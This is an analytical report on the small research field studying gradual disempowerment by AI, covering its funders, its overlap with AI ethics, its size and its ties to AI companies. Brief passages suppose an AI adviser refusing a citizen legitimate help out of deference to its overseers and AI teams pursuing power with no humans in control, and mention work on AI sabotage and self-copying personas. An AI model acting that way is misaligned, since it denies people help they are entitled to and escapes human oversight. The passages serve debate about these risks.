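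Some of the money is for better statistics and for helping people through job losses. The rest is for new institutions that would give people lasting claims on economic growth, such as public wealth funds modelled on those of Norway and Alaska. Siddarth and Zaremba suggest dividends that would adjust automatically, for example if labour's share of income fell. Politicians may find an automatic rule harder to cancel quietly than a yearly budget decision, though a legislature could still repeal it.

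They expected to announce the first initiatives later in 2026. None of the OpenAI Foundation's ten latest headlines in November was about an initiative from this programme. One was about the appointment to its board of Paul Christiano, whose 2019 essay anticipated part of the case for gradual disempowerment.

The Foundation's other programmes resemble work on structural risk but mostly address other problems. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that OpenAI's early team thought the benefits of AI depended mainly on solving alignment, and that he now considers this only one part of the problem. But the resilience programme, which was finalising more than $130 million in grants, concentrates on engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and young people's use of AI. Only young people's use of AI is close to the societal risks on AISI's list. The OpenAI Foundation's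 *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that the fund's first round gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations. That money supports local services, and little of it is likely to produce research.

### Google's outside researchers

Google's charitable arm, Google.org, has committed over $35 million since 2023 to its Digital Futures Fund for think tanks and universities, including the latest $15 million in April 2026. In *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*, Johnson (2026) names American Compass, the Urban Institute and Chile's national AI centre among the new recipients. They will study work and the economy, security and governance, and the infrastructure and energy that AI needs. The infrastructure research may be useful, but a company building data centres would also want it. According to the grants directory Granted AI, Google.org selects recipients mostly by invitation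 and nomination, which makes it hard for an unknown group to get in.

A smaller Google scheme gives researchers more freedom. Google's *AI and economy researchers* lists eight scholars who each receive $100,000 to spend as they wish, plus computing power and early access to new models. Their subjects include inequality and how workers delegate tasks to AI. One of them, Avinash Collis, is also an Economist in Residence at OpenAI. Unrestricted money lets scholars pursue questions Google may not welcome, but studies that need early access to a model depend on Google continuing to provide it.

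Companies also pay for safety research that has little to do with institutions. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped set up the AI Safety Fund, which has over $10 million for evaluating advanced models and making them safer, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

### How the three sources compare

All three sources fund research on jobs, so economists who study displaced workers now have far more places to apply than political scientists who study why governments listen to their citizens. AISI's priorities don't cover whether the government itself would become less accountable if it needed fewer people. Anthropic's five priorities concern workers, income and public services, not the political power of AI companies. Humanity AI is the most likely of the three to fund a critic of those companies, but its first grants went mainly to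 advocacy, journalism and community projects, with little for long-range theory.

| | Scale | Typical recipient | Time horizon | Mostly unfunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI | $500 million pledged over five years; $8 million in the first joint grants | An established public-interest group, with $500,000 | Harms that people already face | How people keep their influence if AI replaces most work |
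| UK public bodies | £4 million for the first systemic safety grants; £23 million for the AI Economics Institute | A university team, with up to £200,000 | About a year per grant; current and near-future AI | Whether a state that needs fewer workers would still serve its citizens |
| AI companies | $200 million from Anthropic, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, over $35 million from Google.org | A think tank, university or large nonprofit | Six months for OpenAI's small grants; the large funds also plan for long-term change | The political power of AI companies |

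## Where does the field sit between alignment and AI ethics?

Research on gradual disempowerment is close to alignment in its people, venues and funding, but its subject is closer to AI ethics. Several of its founders came from alignment research and still publish on the same forums. They write about jobs, corporate lobbying and democratic accountability, which AI ethics scholars have studied for years. Recent studies have measured how far apart the two larger fields are, but none of them counts structural risk separately.

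### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics research. They took 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 terms typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics, and had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else. From the 6,442 papers left, they built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two.

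In that network, 83.1% of collaborations were between members of the same community. The split is less clean than that figure suggests, because just over half of the authors had used terms from both lists.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, carried 58.0% of those chains. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9%. So most of the concentration exists because a few people have many co-authors, which would be true with or without a divide.

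The table gives the share of pairs that a chain of a given length can connect.

| Length of chain | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Up to 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Up to 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Short chains are rarest between ethics and safety researchers. With longer chains, an ethics researcher is slightly easier to connect to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. The two groups are divided, since fewer mixed pairs are connected within five steps than the 21.5% expected if the labels were random, but ethics researchers are also fairly scattered among themselves.

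We can't tell from this study whether people who work on structural risk are among the 46, whom Roytburg and Miller don't name. They also left out preprints and the 2025 proceedings of ICML and NeurIPS, which excludes *Gradual Disempowerment*, a preprint later published at ICML 2025. They have released their data, so somebody could look up particular authors, but people who publish mainly on forums would still be missing.

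Their search terms suggest that the subject spans both fields. "Job automation", "economic displacement" and "power asymmetry" are on the ethics list, while "existential risk" and "race to the bottom" are on the safety list. A paper arguing that job automation could lead to an existential catastrophe would count as mixed, as only 9.5% of the papers in the sample did.

### On the edge of both fields

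A newer count suggests that structural risk is a marginal subject in both fields. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it slightly exceeded that of ethics. But 72% of the safety papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), provoking models into bad behaviour, or alignment training. Only 28 of 2,182 were mainly about governance, strategy or the welfare of AI systems. Of 4,226 ethics papers, 58 were mainly about labour and data work, and 33 about environmental and societal impact.

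Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety, based on the risks that AI companies' own safety frameworks cover, so they would have found more with a broader one. They also read only titles and abstracts. Even so, few researchers in either field work on how AI changes institutions, despite the fields' size.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who proposed the accumulative model of AI risk, has also studied the divide between AI ethics and safety. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, including preprints. They found that only safety researchers try to imagine the world after AGI, while ethics researchers pay much more attention to AI's present effects on working conditions. Research on gradual disempowerment needs both perspectives, since it concerns what happens to workers' influence after AGI.

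Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model rate how far each paper dealt with the other field's concerns. By this measure 95.4% of the papers were "disengaged", and only 59 seriously tried to connect the two fields. The researchers describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, which is too strong for what they measured. A paper on making a face-recognition system fairer would get the same label for not mentioning loss of control, even though it had no reason to.

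Papers that connect alignment and AI ethics are often about whose values an AI model should have. Structural risk concerns a different question, who would hold power even if the model had good values. Kasirzadeh is the clearest example of a link between the fields because she has worked on both and now has a post at Google DeepMind as well as her university one.

She also fits a pattern described in *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of 200 AI safety papers by a group of social science PhD students. It found that a few researchers with several affiliations held the network together, and that many of them had moved between universities and companies. David Duvenaud and Anton Korinek have similar careers. The result is preliminary, because the students were still asking readers to check their data.

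### Shared forums and funders

Duvenaud uses the forums where alignment researchers publish to post workshop announcements and experiments on AI personas that copy themselves. The Future of Life Institute, which funds safety research, interviewed him about gradual disempowerment on its podcast. Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, another funder, gave a keynote at the first workshop. The organisers' early list for the second workshop, published in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, included the Future of Life Institute's co-founder Max Tegmark and, tentatively, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, but neither was on the later draft programme.

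This closeness has helped a small field find an audience and funding quickly. It also means that the field's most persistent critics accept that AI may soon outperform humans at nearly everything, but disagree about what happens next.

### Would aligned advisers be enough?

Kulveit and colleagues wrote that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment. In the forum debate that followed, one critic replied that alignment would be enough, at least to avoid an existential catastrophe, if each system were truly loyal to the person it served.

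Suppose every director of a company has an honest and very capable AI adviser. Before the board hands control to an automated system, each director can ask the adviser, "Will I still be in charge in ten years?" If the answer is no, the director votes against the plan. The directors don't have to cooperate or care about humanity; they only have to want to keep their own power. The critic thought shareholders and heads of government would behave the same way, and found it hard to believe that such powerful people would never ask.

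Defenders of the paper doubted that leaders are so free to act on advice. A chief executive or prime minister gets power and status partly by serving an institution, and may lose both by resisting what it rewards. One defender imagined an adviser that tells a citizen the government needs massive reform, then politely refuses to help because its overseers would consider this destabilising. The same defender thought that today's AI systems are not aligned with individual users, and that nobody is seriously trying to align them.

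Another defender made an argument based on competition, imagining two teams of people and AI systems fighting for survival. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same thing, on condition that the humans stay in charge. The defender expected Team A to win, with no humans in control of it.

The critic asked why the condition should lower Team B's chance of winning by much. A loyal AI could compete just as hard as a disloyal one and let the humans decide later what to do with the winnings. Keeping the humans alive would be cheap, since feeding everyone on Earth costs roughly 1% of world output. Team B's chance of winning would still be almost 50%.

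If alignment were unsolved, Team B would have to spend time on it. The critic supposed that Team B was equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and that it spent one month on safety. Team B would then need to start more than a month ahead, which has a one-in-three chance. If the safety work had a 50% chance of succeeding, Team B would win with its humans in charge one time in six. The critic would blame these poor odds on a failure of alignment, not on gradual disempowerment.

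So the disagreement is largely about whether keeping people in charge creates a one-time or a permanent competitive disadvantage. The defender thought it would be permanent because a careful owner has to test each new system before relying on it, even if the system is perfectly aligned, while a reckless rival skips the tests. Carlsmith's keynote suggests another lasting disadvantage. According to Schaeffer's notes, he distinguished the extra expense of building and running aligned AI from the cost of the values themselves. For example, a lender that refuses to exploit confused customers gives up some profit, however faithfully its AI follows orders. Better alignment methods could reduce the extra expense but not the lost profit.

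The critic has the stronger argument on the narrow point. A small disadvantage doesn't remove every human from power, and neither the paper nor its defenders showed that the disadvantage would be large and lasting. But this is little comfort to most people. When another commenter challenged the critic, the critic agreed that all humans might quickly be out of work, and claimed only that some would keep control and could cheaply support the rest. That would be an extreme concentration of power. Aligned advisers help people keep power they already have, so they would do more for a director with a board vote than for a worker the company has replaced.

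Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, as one measure among many. They also want research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep human values and influence in a whole society of people and AI systems. Alignment researchers could contribute to this research, but much of it is political science.

### Few shared citations or speakers

Kulveit and colleagues list economics, political science, sociology and anthropology among the disciplines needed for their problem, but they don't mention AI ethics. About twenty of the 70 works they cite are on AI safety or existential risk. None of the 70 is by the AI Now Institute, Meredith Whittaker, Timnit Gebru, Data & Society, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, or Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

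Timing explains some of these omissions, since AI Now's *Artificial Power* and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on normal technology came out later in 2025. But Whittaker's essay on corporate control of research came out in 2021, and Acemoglu and Johnson's *Power and Progress* in 2023. The omission of *Power and Progress* is especially surprising because it is about how workers gain and lose bargaining power when technology changes.

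Kulveit and colleagues engage with some ethics research but miss the scholars best known for criticising the power of AI companies. They discuss a paper from a 2021 conference on AI, ethics and society, in which Dominic Leggett argues that corporations already pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. Leggett adds that where regulation is weak, the law may even oblige corporations to do harm if that benefits shareholders. Kulveit and colleagues also cite work on the ethics of automated recruitment and on AI's gradual damage to human rights.

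That group is also absent from the workshops' three speaker lists, which name thirty people. The closest are Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, whose San Diego talk was called "Resisting Disempowerment", according to *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*. Other speakers covered subjects that ethics scholars also study. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation discussed how to upgrade democratic institutions, and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute argued that alignment plans must consider the institutions that build and use AI. The lists don't show whether any of the better-known critics declined an invitation.

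Some critics of the AI safety movement might well decline to work with its researchers because of the origins of its ideas, though those origins can't settle questions such as whether wages will collapse. Silva and Oduro cite an argument by Gebru and Émile Torres that the movement inherited its idea of intelligence from the eugenics movement, which ranked people by supposed worth. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's view outright, although fewer than 2% did so.

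The two groups rarely share funders either. Humanity AI's first grants supported AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society, while Kulveit's group has relied partly on Jaan Tallinn, who also funds alignment research. The fairness track of Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund is a small exception, since it has supported research closer to AI ethics.

### Who has power to lose?

The disagreement about ideas begins with the first claim in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that markets and governments broadly give people what they want. Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that they are not arguing about whether these systems are just, which is the main issue for many ethics scholars. A content moderator in Nairobi who lost her job after trying to organise a union had little influence to begin with, so a warning that "humanity" may lose control could seem to her to be about other people.

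Silva and Oduro also question whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. They found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract, and only 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the prosperous white man as if he represented everyone.

This criticism does not refute the disempowerment argument, because people with little influence can still lose what they have. But it does affect the remedies, because a plan to preserve people's present share of influence could succeed without improving the moderator's position.

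Research on structural risk is also open to the complaints that alignment and AI ethics researchers make about each other. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", that speculative future risks take money and attention from people AI is harming now, and a "scoping argument", that calls for justice are too vague for engineers to act on. An ethics scholar could make the first complaint about *Gradual Disempowerment*, and an alignment researcher could make the second, because engineers can't retrain institutions such as parliaments the way they retrain models.

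The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is an obvious place to bring safety and ethics researchers together. Its second conference included a paper by Roytburg and Miller, who point out that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

Alignment and ethics researchers may find it easier to share methods than worldviews. Kulveit and colleagues want to measure how far AI has taken over decisions in courts, companies and government, but have no established way to do it. Ethics researchers have more practice at studying institutions from the inside. In Silva and Oduro's count, about 10% of ethics papers used data from human participants and 5% audited a system, compared with 1.1% and 0.4% of safety papers. A team with experience in both fields could follow one benefits office as it automates, and record each year which decisions its staff can still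 overturn and whether claimants can still reach someone with the authority to overturn them.

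## How large is the field, and how independent is it?

Perhaps 30 people work on structural AI risk under that name. The number is roughly 300 if it includes the economists, company teams and ethics scholars who study the same shifts in power. Many of the best-known researchers have worked for or advised AI companies, and most of the nonprofits rely on a few donors.

### Published counts

80,000 Hours knows of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" who are trying to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and even fewer working on it full time. By comparison, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. "Control" here means safeguards that prevent disaster even if an AI system is misaligned.

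The figure of 1,000 is probably too high for what it describes. It comes from McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates that 600 people do technical safety research and another 500 do non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The 500 include 50 people at the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act, and 15 at the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of the safety community. Few of them would say they work on alignment.

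McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made "an intuitive guess". One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Another noticed that McAleese's estimates for earlier years had risen since a similar count in 2022, and suggested that the true number of technical researchers in 2025 might be 50–100% higher than estimated, or 900 to 1,200 instead of 600. But part of the rise in the earlier years' estimates came from a change in method, because McAleese now assumes that each organisation has always had its current number of staff.

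Even the low figure of 600 technical researchers is about 20 times the number who work on power concentration, so the gap is large even if the totals are inexact.

### How much money is there?

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant round on AI-enabled power concentration, the Future of Life Institute's $4 million call, though it said more money was available privately. Longview Philanthropy has since run its own call but hasn't published the total funding. Ten grants of its typical size could total from $1 million to $20 million a year, so we can't tell whether public funding has grown slightly or several times over.

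Smaller funding sources have appeared too. Forethought offered newcomers consulting contracts and seed funding. In *II. Coordination and accountability*, Foresight Institute invites work on how people can "stay empowered as delegation to AI increases", wording close to the language of gradual disempowerment.

The largest recent pledges come from Anthropic's research fund, the OpenAI Foundation's economic programme and Humanity AI, and together amount to $950 million. That is about 190 times the roughly $5 million that the Future of Life Institute offered for work on power concentration and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for the most relevant groups in 2025. But the pledges will take years to spend, and much of the money will go to job training, education or better statistics. Counting them as funding for structural risk would overstate the money available to the field, where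 some researchers may still lack funding for next year's salary.

### Three ways to count the same field

The number of people depends even more on how the field is defined. The table includes anyone who spends a substantial part of their working time on the subject, starting with people who study it under the name "structural risk".

| Who counts | People added | Likely duplicates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
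| People who work on the risk by name | 30 | – | 30 |
| Plus economists and company teams | 75 | 5 | 100 |
| Plus ethics scholars | 230 | 10 | 320 |

For the first row, McAleese lists five people at ACS in Prague and two at Formation Research. The other 23 are assumptions: a third of Forethought's 15 staff, five people in Toronto and Montreal, eight at organisations such as the Institute for Law & AI and Redwood Research, and five students or independent researchers.

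The second row starts with the sixteen studies in the NBER book on transformative AI. With two or three authors each, that is about 40 economists. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* puts the Anthropic Institute at around 30 people, but these include the Frontier Red Team, which mainly tests what AI systems can do. If a third of the 30 are on that team, about 20 remain. The 15 people added for OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are a guess.

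The third row includes AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, which have 15 people each on McAleese's list. DAIR, Data & Society and similar groups might add 50. Silva and Oduro found 58 conference papers mainly about labour and data work. At three authors each, those papers would represent perhaps 150 different people.

It is easy to count people twice because the same people appear at several organisations. Anton Korinek co-directs an initiative at the University of Virginia, co-edited the NBER book and works at Anthropic, so a count made organisation by organisation could include him three times. McAleese's spreadsheet originally listed Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. An extra 40 people would barely change a total of 1,100, but they would more than double the figure in the first row of the table.

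The number of economists is especially uncertain. Jan Kulveit thought only five to ten were engaging seriously with the world after AGI, whereas more than 200 economists and other researchers signed the July 2026 statement covered in *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Using 200 instead of 40 would raise the final total to 480. The number is much larger under a still broader definition, with *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference guide, citing an 80,000 Hours estimate that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks.

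The first row is probably the relevant one for someone deciding whether the field needs another researcher. A government that wants advice on how AI is changing employers' power can ask at least ten times as many people as that row counts.

### Missing countries and disciplines

McAleese's lists cover more than 100 organisations, most of them American or British. Five Chinese groups together have 45 staff, about 4% of the total, and no organisation is recognisably from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The lists come from the English-speaking safety community, so they may miss groups that publish in other languages. Still, they contain little evidence that people in the countries Anna Yelizarova expects to lose export jobs are helping to study that risk.

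Scholars of AI ethics have reached further, through projects such as the Data Workers' Inquiry. The gap is harder to close because Longview can't make grants to individuals in China or India.

The range of disciplines is narrow too. 80,000 Hours suggests that people trained in philosophy, history, economics, sociology or political science could be particularly useful. Yet only two of the 70 technical organisations on McAleese's list, ACS and one other, are classed as "interdisciplinary", and each has five staff. Historians seem especially scarce. Raymond Douglas wanted essays on how earlier elites lost power, but the fullest historical study of technology and bargaining power, *Power and Progress*, is by two economists.

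Economists are less scarce, though The Economist's *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* (2026) found most academic economists "oddly uninterested" in AI's effects and described the centre of the subject as moving out of universities. Interest may be growing. Daron Acemoglu, long sceptical that AI will raise productivity much, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. Economists who accept that forecast have a reason to study displaced workers, even if they don't believe AI will replace nearly everyone.

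### Ties to companies and donors

Duvenaud spent a sabbatical at Anthropic in 2023–24, where he ran projects on jailbreaks and sabotage and led the team that tested whether the company's models were aligned. He has also advised Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, and received a research award from Google. He co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* after the sabbatical and later worked with Anthropic staff on the study of Claude conversations.

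These ties don't seem to have made him more optimistic in public, and the study of Claude was hardly flattering to Anthropic. But he and his co-authors needed Anthropic's permission to see the data, and a researcher who wanted to study ChatGPT in the same way would need OpenAI's.

Korinek joined Anthropic's economic advisory council in 2025, when UVA Darden (2025) reported that he hoped to inform decision-makers about the "economic implications of what they are creating". Nine months later he became one of the Anthropic Institute's founding hires. He now connects a university programme, the profession's main book on the subject and a company that sells the technology.

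Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz wrote about the falling value of human labour in 2017, four years before Anthropic existed, so the company can't have been the source of his central warning. As his employer, Anthropic is more likely to affect which questions he takes up next. His scenarios for the company leave out politics, but so do most economic models, so this omission isn't evidence of pressure.

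Donor ties are just as close. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, which includes Coefficient in its list of places to do research on gradual disempowerment and discloses the funding in a footnote to that list. William MacAskill co-founded both 80,000 Hours and Forethought, and Rose Hadshar of Forethought wrote the profile that estimates how few people work on power concentration.

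80,000 Hours ranks problems partly by how neglected they are, so a low count makes this problem look like a better career choice. The count may still be right, and the first row of the table gives a similar figure. But it would be useful for an outsider with nothing to gain from the ranking to check both the count and the argument.

Several groups also depend on the same funders. Jaan Tallinn's fund has supported ACS and Forethought, and Coefficient funds Redwood and 80,000 Hours. If Tallinn lost interest in gradual disempowerment, Kulveit's group, ACS, could lose much of its income, however good its research was.

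### Does the money steer the questions?

The best evidence on donors is Campos and Schiff's history of the field in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, had made $330 million in grants by 2023. It paid for training, conferences, fellowships and new organisations, so its view of the problem influenced who entered the field as well as what they studied.

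Campos and Schiff think this matters more in AI safety than in most charitable work because results are so hard to see. An environmental funder can measure whether a river is cleaner, but a funder trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened has to rely on its own theory of how it might happen, and may never learn that the theory was wrong.

Critics say Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI helped the company speed up AI development. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over safety. Nobody can check what would have happened without the grant.

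In its early years, the safety community treated AI risk mainly as a technical problem. Campos and Schiff argue that this left less room for the kind of public campaigns that helped the environmental movement. They add that friendships between funders and AI company leaders may discourage grants for work those leaders would find hostile. Their chapter explains how donors could shape research but doesn't compare the conclusions of people who received grants with those of people who didn't.

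Donor preferences could help explain why structural risk has attracted so few people. Duvenaud offers a different reason, that gradual disempowerment is "much less shovel-ready as a discipline" than work on AI systems that turn against their developers. A funder can pay an engineer to test a model next month, but a political scientist studying disempowerment may first have to work out what to measure.

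A study in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson shows how far people and computing power have moved into industry, but its figures don't show whether the move changed researchers' conclusions. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) provides more direct testimony, though from only a few people.

Stephen Casper, who helped organise the San Diego workshop and is now a professor at Harvard, thinks companies can narrow research without hiring anyone. Many of his colleagues at MIT could imagine working for Anthropic one day, which gives them a reason to avoid topics or recommendations the company would dislike. Casper has publicly promised never to work for a large technology company. A friend who works in Congress told him that lawmakers prefer experts with some tie to the industry, so independent researchers may have less influence.

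Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026, said AI companies sometimes focus more on a future in which every worker is automated than on jobs getting worse or employers using AI as a reason to restructure. The same concern applies to research on structural risk, because an AI company may find even an alarming study of wages after AGI more comfortable than a study of how its customers treat their staff this year.

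Funders with different interests can also exclude the same sceptics. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* is based on the premise that "incremental policy reforms won't be enough", so a proposal to enforce current competition law more strictly could do as badly there as in the Future of Life Institute's call.

### Data, disclosure and scarce money

The strongest reply to the critics is that companies have information nobody else has. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, say that staff at leading developers use models months before the public can. They stayed at universities because they worry about expertise collecting in what they call the "Silicon Tower", but the early access they describe also explains why a curious economist would want to join a developer.

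Anthropic has promised that its institute will use this access to report candidly on what it learns, according to Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026). Jack Clark says the research produces better data for the world even when the findings are negative. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's effects on workers, expects the newly hired economists to push for more data. She worries that society loses a good deal if the few experts who both understand the technology and have the public's trust can't speak freely.

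Access helps with some questions much more than others. Mishkin told Tiku that researchers can't learn from chat records whether an outsourced worker is about to lose a job, but they can by watching a company reorganise its work. A researcher with access to a call centre could study that without help from an AI company.

Disclosure is a weaker safeguard. Charles I. Jones, who is on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI in July 2026. Anthropic says he serves as an independent expert. Because his job at Anthropic is public, other members can take it into account when he gives advice, but they can't do the same for any study that Anthropic never published.

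Brad Carson, a former university president, says former academics now working at technology companies have sent him policy papers that their employers wouldn't let them release. He didn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check the claim, and he has his own tie to the industry as chair of a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic. A contract guaranteeing the right to publish would address this problem better than a funding disclosure at the end of a paper.

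The last reply is that there may be no other money. Casper would accept AI company funding that came through a third party, and points to the uncertainty over federal support for science. He said that avoiding every questionable source would be like being "a fish who doesn't want to swim in water". Safety donors can make a similar case. Campos and Schiff point out that these donors began funding AI safety before it had university programmes or recognised qualifications, when few other funders would have taken the risk.

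Guggenheim reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, many of whom will soon be extremely rich, are looking for causes to support. Their donations could make the field less dependent on Tallinn and Coefficient's main donors, but their wealth would come from the companies whose power some of the research needs to examine. A donor who still held Anthropic shares might readily fund a study of retraining but hesitate to fund one that recommended breaking up Anthropic. Donors could reduce this conflict by selling their shares first or letting an outside panel choose the grants.
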